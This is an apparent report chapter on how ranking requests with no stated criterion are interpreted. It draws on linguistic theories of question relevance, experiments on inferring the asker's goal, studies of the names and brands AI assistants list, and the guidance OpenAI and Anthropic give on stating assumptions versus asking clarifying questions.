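Without an answer, the pupil has a one in two chance of being right, whoever they pick. Either answer makes success certain, so each is worth the half it adds to the pupil's chance. The quiz-setter starts with a one in eight chance. The first answer leaves four combinations open and raises the chance to one in four, while the second makes success certain.

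Linguists say that a question has a mention-some reading when a few examples are enough, and a mention-all reading when it needs the full list. Van Rooy's standard example is "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" If the station sells them, "at the station" completely solves the asker's problem, whether or not the palace sells them too. A full list of sellers can be expected to help at least as much as a single one, but it often helps no more, and then van Rooy prefers the less informative answer because it takes less effort. By this rule the pupil's question is mention-some and the quiz-setter's is mention-all, although they use the same words. *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, a companion paper, is about when questions have a mention-some reading. The pupil asks for ten but needs only one, so a good teacher might point this out and suggest Gutenberg.

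Even for a mention-some question, not every example is a good answer. Van Rooy points out that someone who asks where to buy Stephen King's books wants a nearby shop, not one in another city. Similarly, the pupil wants a person the school library has several books about.

The same reasoning helps to choose the comparison class. Van Rooy proposes that a question such as "Who will come to the concert?" covers all and only the people who could affect the asker's decision, rather than everyone in the hall. Similarly, if the pupil's essay has to be about science, the question excludes generals without anyone having to say so.

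Van Rooy acknowledges that the formula can, oddly, give useful news a negative value. In one of his tables, with three equally likely worlds, the three available actions have expected utilities of 2, 3 and 5/3, so the asker would choose the second. If she then learns something that rules out one particular world, the expected utility of the second action falls to 1 and the best alternative has 2.5. UV(C) is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, although the news has stopped her from making a mistake. An older measure from statistics uses the updated utilities of both the new best action and the old one, which gives 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. But it gives zero to answers that only make the asker surer of her plan, and van Rooy wants to count those too. The two measures agree when averaged over all the possible answers to a question, so the choice between them matters little for judging whether a question is worth asking.

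Van Rooy's theory improves on Roberts's for rankings because it explains how much to say as well as what is relevant, but applying it requires knowing more about the asker. Benz's *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers* starts from a similar idea but treats asking and answering as one decision problem for two people who want exactly the same outcome. That assumption fits the friend who helps with the quiz, but not a friend who will be playing in it.

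### What a top ten implies about the people left off

On the partition account, an answer to "Who is sick?" names everyone who is sick and implies that the list is complete. A speaker can easily cancel this implication without contradiction by saying "Ann is sick, and there may be others." A questioner can also ask for an incomplete list from the start, as in "Who, for example, came to the party?" In *Mention Some of All*, the linguist Paul Dekker follows Grice in explaining the difference between complete and incomplete lists by what speakers assume about each other's beliefs and intentions.

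A top-ten list implies that every candidate left off it ranks eleventh or lower, so a list drawn from a hundred candidates also ranks ninety people it doesn't name below the ten it does. If a friend says "These are the ten most important people" and leaves out Charles Darwin, the quiz-setter can infer that the friend ranks him below those ten, provided he was a candidate. The quiz-setter would learn little about Darwin from his absence if the friend had said "Here are ten important people".

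A reader still can't tell why someone is missing from a list. If Darwin is missing, the author may have ranked him below the others, left scientists out of the comparison, or forgotten him. Readers will naturally assume the first only if they trust the author to know the field and to have considered everyone in it. They are more likely to trust a historian's list in this way than a classmate's.

What an omission implies also depends on the asker's purpose. Van Rooy imagines a game in which the player with the most valuable Beatles autograph wins, and a John Lennon autograph beats one by George Harrison or Ringo Starr. A player who answers "John Lennon" to "Which Beatle's autograph do you have?" leaves open whether they also have one by Starr, because it makes no difference in this game. Similarly, if a pupil needs one case for an essay and the teacher names only Gutenberg, the pupil should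 not conclude that Newton mattered less.

### Experiments on guessing the asker's goal

Van Rooy's calculation assumes that the answerer knows the asker's decision problem, but in practice the answerer often has to guess it from the question and a little context. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied this in 1979 with telephone calls to liquor merchants. The caller asked whether a bottle of Jim Beam whiskey cost more than $5. Merchants more often answered just "yes" or "no" if the caller had first said that they had $5 to spend, and more often gave the exact price if the caller had said only that they wanted to buy some bourbon.

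Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, in *Why do you ask?*, turned this kind of guess into a formula. If g is a goal and q is the question asked, then

P(g | q) ∝ P(q | g) × P(g)

A goal is likely if it is common and a person who had it would have chosen this question. The answerer then picks the reply that works best on average across the likely goals.

Researchers tested the idea with a guessing game. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were behind four gates. The questioner had to find one of them, and could ask only "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?" The answerer knew where each animal was but not which one the questioner wanted, and replied by opening one gate. The researchers recruited 125 people, who each played both roles, and excluded 11 who said the instructions had confused them.

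When people were asked about a dog, they mostly revealed the poodle, although the dalmatian is also a dog. Someone looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name, so a question about a dog probably came from someone looking for the poodle. Similarly, most people revealed the cat when asked about a pet and the whale when asked about an animal. A model in which the answerer infers the questioner's goal in this way correlated with people's choices at r = 0.95. A model in which the answerer addresses only the literal question reached 0.8 and could not explain why people preferred the poodle. The comparison is based on 16 response rates from a very simple game, but the pattern is clear.

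The formula also shows how the wording of a ranking request can reveal its purpose. Suppose that half of the people who want such a list are pupils and half are quiz-setters, and that 60% of the pupils but only 20% of the quiz-setters would say "important" (the others might say "famous"). Hearing "important" then raises the probability that the speaker is a pupil from 50% to 75%. However, the players in the experiment could choose from only four questions, which did not include "poodle?", whereas a real quiz-setter could have added "for a quiz". It is hard to interpret the absence of such a phrase, since the speaker may have thought the purpose too obvious to mention.

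People also use the asker's goal to decide what to add to an answer. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), 162 people each typed replies to four questions drawn from 30 short scenarios. In one scenario, a customer asks for iced tea in a bar that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. The most common kind of reply offered only the best substitute, here iced coffee. Few people listed everything, and hardly anyone suggested only the wine.

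Iced coffee is also the drink most like iced tea, so people might just have matched similar things. In a second experiment, with 130 recruits, the researchers kept the question and the available items the same but changed the situation. For example, a friend asks for a blanket, and you have bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. The sleeping bag is the useful substitute if the friend is having guests to stay, but the bubble wrap is if the friend is packing a mirror. Across the 12 scenarios, people's suggestions changed with the situation, which similarity alone cannot explain.

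The researchers gave the same scenarios to several language models, including a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested GPT-3 with and without one worked example of a question and a good reply. The table shows four of the seven kinds of reply from the second experiment.

| Reply | People | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers only the most useful item | 33% | 6% | 54% |
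| Offers only the most similar item | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| Lists every item | 3% | 42% | 0% |
| Offers nothing | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Explaining the reasoning without giving a sample reply helped less, and GPT-3 still listed everything 39% of the time. The 54% may overstate how well GPT-3 did, because the most useful item always came first in the models' version of the scenario. GPT-3 is also long obsolete, but the kind of error it made is interesting. It listed everything and left the choice to the asker.

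Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people may list less partly because typing takes effort. A later model of the same data, in *Relevant answers to polar questions* (2025), gives this some support. In it, Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues combine the guess about the asker's goal with van Rooy's idea of utility. They score a reply by its usefulness for the asker's likely decision and by how much it tells them about the world, then subtract a penalty for length. Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistic theories, works through a simplified version for the bar example. On a scale of ten, offering only iced coffee has an expected usefulness of about 5.6, and listing all three drinks about 7.1, since the customer might want any of them. The length penalty, nearly a point for each drink mentioned, reverses that order and puts iced coffee ahead by about 4.3 to 4.0. A language model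 can write extra items with almost no effort, although the user still has to read them.

The model's weight on usefulness is less convincing. The best-fitting weight was 0.96 out of 1 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second. If people follow one rule, it is odd that the rule changes so much between two similar tasks.

Newer language models at least have the knowledge that such guesses require. In *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to rate how satisfied someone who wanted one item would be with another. Its ratings closely matched people's, with R² values of 0.92 and 0.87 for the two sets of scenarios. This does not show that the model uses this knowledge when it answers questions. The scenarios are also easier than the running example in one respect, because nearly everyone agrees about what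 a thirsty customer wants.

### How people repair a wrong guess

A first guess doesn't have to be right, because people can correct each other. Clark, the psychologist who studied the calls to liquor merchants, later developed a theory of grounding with several colleagues. On this theory, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when the speaker and listener have established that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purposes. A nod may be enough for a casual remark, while someone taking down a telephone number will often read it back.

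Clark and his colleagues proposed that people try to keep their joint effort low, not just their own. So a speaker can sensibly say something short and rough and let the other person ask for more. In an experiment that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986, one person described abstract shapes so that a partner who could not see them could arrange a matching set in the same order. The describers used about 41 words per shape in the first round and 8 in the sixth, because by then each pair had agreed on names for the shapes. A pupil and teacher who have spent a term together have built up similar shortcuts, which may include the word "important".

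In conversation, the teacher and the pupil can work out together what the pupil's request means. The teacher might ask "People like Gutenberg?", and the pupil might reply that the essay can't be only about inventors. Those two short turns settle the criterion and part of the comparison class. The teacher's example serves as a clarifying question, and it is easier to answer than a question about what "important" means.

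The asker can also repair a misunderstanding after the full answer, if they notice that something is wrong. The quiz-setter will notice at once that Cai Lun is a poor choice for a pub quiz, but a pupil who does not know most of the names cannot check the list this way.

Librarians have long dealt with this problem through the reference interview, a conversation in which they find out what a visitor needs. In a 1968 article, the information scientist Robert Taylor distinguished four stages of a question. It begins as a vague need that the person may be unable to put into words, becomes a conscious but unclear description in their mind, and then becomes a clear statement. Finally, the person adapts that statement to what they think the library can supply. Taylor called the result the compromised need. For example, a pupil who is unsure how to begin an essay might ask where the biographies are.

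Taylor found that librarians work back from the last stage towards the earlier ones. They try to establish the subject, why the person is asking, their background, how the question fits the library's organisation, and what kind of answer would be acceptable. The reasons for asking matter especially, because people often cannot define what they want but can explain why they need it. So in the running example, "What is it for?" is probably a better question than "What do you mean by important?" The idea of a compromised need also suggests that "List the ten most important people" might be a compromise. People know that an assistant can produce a list, so they may ask for one when they need help with an argument.

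### Where the theory gives no verdict

Many people who ask for the ten most important people in history are only curious, and Van Rooy's account is not much help with them. It can treat them in two ways. If nothing the asker does will depend on the answer, every possible answer has a value of zero on the statistical measure, and the preference for less effort makes silence the best response. If the asker simply wants to know what the world is like, the best answer is the most informative one, with no obvious place to stop. A curious person wants something between these extremes, but the account gives no way to work out how much. Roberts's stack has a similar gap, because a question at the bottom of the stack has no larger question beneath it to rule out any of its readings.

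A clear purpose may also leave the weights open. The pupil's essay needs a ranking by influence, but that doesn't determine how to weigh influence on religion against influence on technology. Van Rooy's formula works with answers that are true in some possible worlds and false in others. People can agree on every fact and still disagree about the weights, so "Newton was more important than Muhammad" is not obviously an answer of this kind until someone sets the weights.

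When the answerer knows nothing about the asker, the answer depends on P(g), the probability of each goal before anyone has spoken. The theory uses these probabilities but does not supply them. When Hawkins and colleagues applied their model to Clark's telephone calls, they set the probabilities by hand, including a 40% chance that a caller wanted to know about credit cards. In the guessing game they gave the four goals equal probability, which is reasonable when the experimenter chooses the goals. No one has a comparable list of the reasons why people ask about important figures in history. A teacher can estimate the probabilities from years of teaching, and a friend who runs quizzes can estimate them from past quizzes. If a stranger asked them both the same question, they could both apply the formula correctly and still produce different lists of ten people.

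## What lists do assistants give when no criterion is stated?

An AI assistant usually knows less about the user than a teacher or a friend would. If the user gives no criterion and the assistant doesn't ask for one, the answer depends on the assistant's training, any web pages it finds and partly on chance. Researchers have studied these answers by giving assistants the same request many times and counting the names in the responses.

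### A few names in nearly every answer

The test closest to the running example is *One world, one opinion?* (Goethals and Rhue, 2024), which put questions such as "Who is the greatest poet?" to three models that are now outdated: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The questions combined five superlatives (greatest, most important, most influential, most impactful and most famous) with fifteen occupations, counting "leader" and "person" as occupations. Another model translated each question into ten languages and the answers back into English, and a program extracted the names. Five runs of every combination produced 11,250 answers, or 750 for each occupation.

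In every occupation, one name appeared in more than two thirds of the answers.

| Occupation | Most frequent name | Second name | Different names in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | Alan Turing, 96.4% | John von Neumann, 48.5% | 119 |
| Artist | Leonardo da Vinci, 93.2% | Pablo Picasso, 67.7% | 227 |
| Composer | Mozart, 86.5% | Beethoven, 82.3% | 208 |
| Leader | Gandhi, 70.0% | Nelson Mandela, 61.1% | 260 |
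| Chemist | Marie Curie, 67.9% | Dmitri Mendeleev, 65.6% | 174 |

Turing's inclusion hardly depended on the wording of the question. He was missing from only 27 of the 750 answers, and each superlative was used for 150 answers. Even if all 27 had come from the same superlative, he would still have appeared in 82% of its answers.

Below the top few names, each occupation has a long tail of people who appear once or twice. Goethals and Rhue measure this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every name appears equally often and approaches 1 if one name gets nearly all the mentions. It was above 0.70 for every occupation. A long tail also raises the coefficient, so a high value doesn't mean the models gave few names. Some of the tail may be noise. In the results for computer scientists, for example, "Tim Berners" and "Lee" appear as separate people with almost identical counts.

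The questions asked for one person, but the answers contained 5.8 names on average. Claude gave 8.6, GPT-4 gave 5.0 and Llama gave 3.8. The average was highest for "person" (8.2) and lowest for "chemist" (4.0), so the models named more people when the category was vaguer. The models seem to have been hedging, but this is uncertain because Goethals and Rhue analysed only which names appeared, not their order or the text around them. An answer with eight names might have given a name for each criterion, or it might have chosen one person and mentioned seven others in passing.

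It is also hard to say whether 96% is too high, because Goethals and Rhue did not ask people the same questions. A group of programmers might name Turing almost as often. The paper suggests putting the questions to people as the next step.

### Superlative, field and language

The choice of superlative made a small difference. "Greatest" produced 6.2 names per answer and 1,098 different names in total, "most important" produced 6.1 and 1,011, and "most famous" produced 5.2 and 886. Goethals and Rhue suggest that people agree more about what makes someone famous than about what makes someone great. That seems plausible, since you can at least count how many people have heard of someone.

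The field mattered more. Across all the answers, the models named 85 economists and 97 physicists, but 365 writers and 384 poets. Goethals and Rhue had expected this, because physical laws, unlike poems, are the same in every language. But the pattern didn't hold in every field. The models named more mathematicians (237) than artists (227), and the leading chemist was much less dominant than the leading artist.

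The language of the question had little effect on the top names. Newton was the most frequent mathematician and Shakespeare the most frequent writer in all ten languages. Even in Bengali, Shakespeare appeared more often than Rabindranath Tagore. Political figures varied more: Gandhi came first in six languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. Language had more effect on the less frequent names. Languages with more similar vocabularies tended to produce more similar sets of names, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.53 depending on the model.

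A friend would treat the language of a question as a clue to who should be considered for the list, since someone who asks in Urdu may well want Urdu poets included. The language of the question seems to have had little effect on the top of these models' lists. It is less clear whether it should have had more. Goethals and Rhue think that agreement across languages may suit physics and mathematics better than literature and politics.

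Newer systems may be somewhat less narrow. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) describes an analysis, published in September 2026, of 27 systems whose answers draw on a wider range of claims than those of three years ago. Even the most varied system's range was nearly 19% below that of a simple web search. The analysis counted claims, not names, so it is only indirect evidence of how often a current model would mention Turing.

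### Why two lists rarely match

An assistant rarely gives the same list twice, although the same famous names keep appearing. SparkToro, which makes audience research software, tested this in late 2025 with Gumshoe, which sells tools for tracking how often AI systems mention a brand. SparkToro's co-founder Rand Fishkin presents the results in the company's *Office Hours* (2026). About 600 volunteers pasted identical requests into ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search and sent back the answers. They asked for recommendations for things such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. The volunteers ran 12 prompts a total of 2,961 times, with 60 to 100 runs of each prompt on each service, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

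ChatGPT and Google had a less than 1 in 100 chance of repeating the same set of brands, and a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating it in the same order. By Fishkin's figures, a user would have to ask about 124 times to see the same set twice, and about 1,429 times to see it twice in the same order.

Randomness in the models explains only part of this. The volunteers used their own accounts and settings, so the assistants may have had different information about each of them. The requests also didn't say how many items to list, because SparkToro's data on real prompts suggested that people almost never do. The average list ranged from about two items to twelve depending on the request, and two lists of different lengths can't match. The running example asks for ten names, which removes that source of variation.

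Lists were also more consistent when there were fewer options to choose from. The Los Angeles area has eleven Volvo dealerships, and the answers included only nine of them in total. For science fiction novels, Google alone listed more than 200 titles. Consistency depended more on the topic than on which assistant the volunteers used.

One cancer hospital, City of Hope, appeared in 69 of 71 ChatGPT answers but came first in only about a third of them. That is still more often than chance unless the lists were very short, since each hospital in a randomly ordered list of six would come first one time in six. Fishkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the order is random and that users should treat first place and twelfth place alike. However, the order is a weak basis for choosing one hospital over another.

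Lists can share most of their names and still almost never match exactly. Suppose an assistant answers the running example with six names it always includes, such as Jesus, Muhammad and Newton, and picks the other four at random from twelve further candidates. There are 495 ways to choose those four, so the chance that a second list has the same members as the first is 1 in 495. Yet any two lists share at least six names, and on average more than seven. Asking again would mostly change the bottom of the list. If the assistant also varied the order, an exact repeat would be even rarer.

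It is therefore more informative to measure how much two lists overlap than to ask whether they match. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, did this for brand recommendations from newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either:

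J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two runs of the same model on the same day scored between 0.50 and 0.61, which would mean about seven shared names in lists of ten. The simple model above averages 0.59. The score between the two companies' models was 0.35, or about five names in ten, and it was almost the same in four separate batches of prompts. So switching from one company's assistant to the other's will usually change the list more than asking the same assistant again.

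The two companies' models overlapped much more in the brands they left out. Jack and colleagues looked at 7,763 cases in which neither model recommended a relevant brand, and sorted them by how close the brand came to being recommended. In 95% of cases the brand dropped out at the same stage with both models, nearly always because it appeared in neither the search results nor the answer. Agreement rose from 81% for the best-known brands to 99.6% for small regional ones, and the overall figure is high mostly because so many of the brands are obscure. In the 450 cases where the brand appeared in the search results or answer of at least one model, it dropped out at the same stage with both only 15% of the time.

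If assistants list historical figures the way they list brands, different assistants would disagree about the ninth and tenth places but leave out the same thousands of lesser-known people. These tests did not cover historical figures, though, and brands differ from them. For example, new products appear every month, while the pool of historical candidates changes slowly.

Fishkin's team also tested how much the wording matters. They asked 142 people to write their own prompt for choosing headphones for a relative who travels a lot. Almost no two prompts were alike, with an average similarity of 0.081 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The team ran these prompts 994 times, and Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in between 55% and 77% of the answers, as Search Engine Journal reports. Fishkin thinks the assistants recognised the same underlying need behind the different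 wordings. But they might also name the best-known headphones whatever the user writes, and the results fit both explanations because every participant had the same need. Giving half of the participants a different need, such as recording music at home, would be a better test.

### What stands in for the criterion

Counting names shows what an assistant gives by default, but not why. To learn more about the standard behind such answers, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked for comparisons instead of lists in *The silicon gaze* (2026). Between March and May 2025, they put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The instructions required the model to pick one of the two names and reply with nothing else. The questions compared countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods on 311 topics, from safety and corruption to bread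 and "vibes".

They turned these answers into rankings as follows:

1. They asked about every pair of places twice, once in each order, because for some questions the model always chose whichever place came first. For 197 countries this takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison.
2. A place that won both times gained a point, and the loser lost one. If the two answers disagreed, neither place scored.
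3. They ranked the places by total points. A country's total could run from −196 to 196.

This resembles the pairwise method that led to Condorcet's paradox, and it had a similar problem. The model sometimes chose A over B and B over C without choosing A over C. That could not happen if it had a fixed score for each country and always picked the higher one. Some of these failures could be noise, since about 3% of repeated questions got a different answer. Still, the final ranking comes partly from the scoring rule, and the model may not have a consistent ranking of its own.

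Kerche and colleagues sort what they found into five types of bias.

| Type | What the researchers think happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with a lot of accessible text, mostly in English, do better | France ranks first for bread, and sub-Saharan Africa ranks low |
| Pattern | The answer follows which words often occur together | Rich countries rank as "smarter", and most African countries rank near the bottom |
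| Averaging | Many different sources shrink to one familiar association | Iran ranks first for its poetry tradition |
| Trope | A harmless-looking stereotype settles the answer | Costa Rica has the best "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something countable replaces a quality that is hard to measure | "Entrepreneurial spirit" seems to follow venture capital |

Proxy bias is the most relevant to ranking requests because it amounts to an unstated default criterion. A user who asks about entrepreneurial spirit might be thinking of street traders in Lagos, but the ranking seems to count only funded start-ups.

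The typology is suggestive, but it rests on the researchers' reading of the maps. They could not inspect the training data, and they did not test statistically whether the rankings follow measures such as venture capital. Several of the types are also hard to tell apart. Iran's first place for poetry may need no special explanation, since many people who know the subject would also rank it first.

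Forced choice has a more basic limitation as evidence of how assistants ordinarily answer, because it allows only a silent default. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it listed several criteria and did not pick a winner, which is close to what this report calls a conditional answer. The countries it mentioned were still all rich and mostly Western, which shows that an assistant can state its criteria and still draw on a narrow comparison class.

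Forced choice can also make a slight preference look decisive. Kerche and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to 0.1. Suppose the model would choose Germany 60% of the time and Brazil 40% at the usual setting of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the ratio of these probabilities to the tenth power, so Germany wins about 98% of the time. The scoring rule then gives Germany the same point as a country the model would always choose.

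Even when the model was told to rank countries, about 16% of the comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. The share was highest for questions about which people are uglier, lazier or more stupid, and lowest for safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that human feedback in training taught the model to avoid judging individuals but not societies.

Assistants that search the web can also take a criterion from the pages they find. *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (Allsopp, 2025) examined 26,283 pages that ChatGPT used as sources for broad product queries. The most prominent type was the recently updated "best X" list, and some of these lists came from companies that had ranked themselves first. Allsopp works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, and using a list as a source does not prove that ChatGPT copied its order. Joey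 and Lorenzo describe what looks like a worse case in *Answer engine optimisation*. When they asked assistants about "impactful" charities, ChatGPT took a large part of one answer from a single ranking site of doubtful quality, so the missing criterion seems to have come from an unknown blogger.

In the comparison by Jack and colleagues, 43% to 52% of the brands that Anthropic's models recommended did not appear in the search queries or results that the researchers could see, compared with 8% to 29% for OpenAI's models. The researchers favor the explanation that Anthropic's models rely more on what they learned in training, although they did not record the full text of the pages that the models opened. If they are right, two assistants given the same request may draw their criteria from different sources, one from recent web pages and the other from older text, and the user can't easily tell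 which.

### Whose question the default answers

An answer that states no criterion may still suit some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues used follow-up questions about the details a short query leaves out to find out which users the default answer suits. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up is whether the user has high blood pressure. The researchers gave each follow-up a set of possible answers. One answer to each follow-up makes up a context, which describes one user who might have sent the query.

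The researchers classified 3,580 queries with GPT-4o's help, and a query could have more than one label. Of these queries, 76% were open-ended, meaning they allowed many detailed answers, and 27% called for something short and specific. Fewer than 2% were ambiguous, and subjective queries were about ten times as common as ambiguous ones. An assistant that checks only for words with two meanings would miss nearly all the requests discussed here.

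To find the default, the researchers had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 queries for each attribute, such as age or culture, without any context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of users. The answers suited people from Western cultures better than others, people on middle and high incomes better than people on low ones, and young and middle-aged adults better than children or older people. They also suited people with a basic knowledge of the topic better than experts.

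Malaviya and colleagues compare this with the bias in psychology towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They rightly treat the result as tentative, since one model was rating another. When people rated a small sample of the same answers, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income. The evidence is therefore stronger for a lean towards Western users than for a lean towards rich ones. Both results are about GPT-4o, and later models may have different defaults.

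Context can also change which model's answers people prefer. Malaviya and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash under three conditions: no context, context shown only to the raters, and context shown to both the raters and the models. The table gives the share of queries on which most raters preferred each model. The rest were ties.

| Who had the context | People: GPT-4o / Gemini | Language models as raters: GPT-4o / Gemini |
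|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Raters only | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Raters and answering models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Language models changed their preference as soon as they were given the context. People did so only when the answers had been written for that context, perhaps because two generic answers can fit a particular user equally badly. Each row of human figures is based on fewer than a hundred queries. Gemini's lead in the first row was about 40 queries to 33, which could easily be chance, but GPT-4o's lead in the last row is less likely to be. For the other two pairs of models, human raters showed the same reversal between Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 but preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 405B throughout.

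The raters' explanations suggest why this happens. When raters had context, they cited style, tone or length less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and cited relevance and completeness more often. A rater who sees only "List the ten most important people in history" cannot judge whether the names suit the person who asked, so a well-written generic list can beat one that would have helped a pupil with an essay.

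## What are assistants told to do, and why do they rarely ask?

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can ask. Developers have published instructions on when their assistants should ask, and for questions like the running example they mostly recommend answering first.

### OpenAI's rule on assumptions and questions

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow it but acknowledges that they don't yet do so fully.

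OpenAI has twice changed the heading of its Model Spec's rule on unclear requests. In the first version, from May 2024, the heading was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In the second, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced in February 2025, it was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. By October 2025 OpenAI had added "Consider uncertainty" at the front. Each revision put something else ahead of asking, although the new headings may only describe more fully what OpenAI always intended. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce a further update in August 2026, but none of the listed changes is about clarifying questions, so the October 2025 rule probably still applies.

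Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant weighs the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. A wrong assumption may produce a poor answer or an irreversible mistake, such as sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. A trivial question wastes the user's time, and OpenAI suggests instead stating an assumption that the user can correct. Before asking, the assistant should also look for the missing information in the conversation, files or the web. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it "typically should take a stab at fulfilling the request" and tell the user what further information would help. Where possible, it should ask its question and start work at the same time.

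OpenAI gives several sample requests with the replies it wants.

| Request | What is missing | Reply that OpenAI wants |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for the user's husband | Tone and personal details | Ask what the user has in mind |
| "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" | Which Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction |
| "Who's on the roster of the giants?" | Which team | Ask, unless the assistant remembers which team the user supports |
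| Translate Python code into JavaScript and output only code | Where the code will run | Assume one environment and name it in a comment |
| Say what a pill is for, from a blurry photo of the bottle | The name of the medicine | Ask for the name |

The requests about Rochester and the Giants both contain a name that could refer to several things. OpenAI does not explain why the assistant should guess which Rochester the user means but ask which Giants. Perhaps a guess of Rochester, New York, is much more likely to be right than a guess of any one of the three teams called the Giants. In the pill example, a wrong guess could be dangerous.

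By these standards, the running example seems to call for a stated default. A list that uses the wrong criterion wastes about a minute of the user's time and does no lasting damage. The best argument for asking is the Valentine's card example, where OpenAI rejects a generic card because it would hardly advance the conversation. But a generic top ten is more useful than a generic card, since a user can learn something from it.

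The Rochester example is a list request without a stated criterion. The user asks for "popular" colleges, and the sample reply begins "Top colleges in Rochester, New York, include". Popular colleges could be the ones with the most students or the most applicants, while "top" suggests academic quality. The reply invites the user to say if they meant another Rochester, but doesn't explain what makes a college popular or mention that "top" may mean something else. So even OpenAI's example of how to state a default covers the place but not the criterion. The example was presumably written to illustrate ambiguous names, but it also shows how easily a writer can overlook a missing criterion.

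OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and this one has the lowest level, "guideline". A user can override a guideline without saying so, if the context makes their wishes clear. For example, the assistant should give a list immediately to someone who has already told it to stop asking questions, but it might reasonably ask a question first if the user has said they are choosing names for a monument.

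### Rankings that people dispute

A separate objectivity rule in OpenAI's document affects rankings whose criterion is a matter of values. By default, the assistant should describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. On moral questions, it should generally not take a stance. The rule has "user" authority, one level above a guideline, so a user or developer has to override it explicitly.

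In one of the examples, the user asks "Is it better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder?", which is in effect a request to rank two candidates without a criterion. The approved reply explains that adoption can save a life and often costs less, while a breeder can offer known traits and health history. It then gives a conditional answer, saying which choice suits which needs, and ends by offering more information rather than asking what the user cares about. OpenAI rejects a reply that calls adoption "the better choice" and lists ethical reasons, because its moralising tone might alienate people who have good reasons to consider a breeder.

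The objectivity rule does not require this treatment for every ranking. OpenAI also warns against false neutrality, and wants a plain "yes" when a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. An assistant can list the ten largest countries without surveying opinions. The running example is harder because any list that includes both Jesus and Muhammad has to place one above the other, unless the assistant says that the order has no meaning.

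Another instruction, from OpenAI, is to present a reply as subjective rather than uncertain when a user asks for an opinion. In a question about importance, "I'm not sure whether Newton was more important than Muhammad" suggests that more research might settle the matter, while "it depends on how much weight you give to science" shows the user what the disagreement is about.

OpenAI also forbids the assistant from pursuing its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or the omission of viewpoints. An assistant that ranks by an unstated criterion does emphasise one standard over others, but usually only out of habit, so calling it an agenda would be a stretch. It could still have much the same effect on a user who takes the list as neutral.

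### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic relies more on judgment than on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

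Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to consider the user's deeper goals and "implicit standards", including ones the user might not think to mention. A criterion for importance can be one of these standards. The pupil in the earlier example might never say "and leave out people who were only famous", but would be unhappy with a list of film stars. They say Claude should find the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". They do not define genuine ambiguity. The running example might qualify because its readings lead to different lists, or it might not because one reading, influence, is more plausible than the rest.

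The system prompt, the instructions that a company puts before each conversation, is more specific. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes a new section, from April 2026, on when to act and when to clarify. In it, Anthropic tells Claude that if a request leaves out minor details, the person usually wants a reasonable attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it can't answer at all without the missing information, for instance because the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as web search or the user's calendar could supply the information, Claude should try that before asking.

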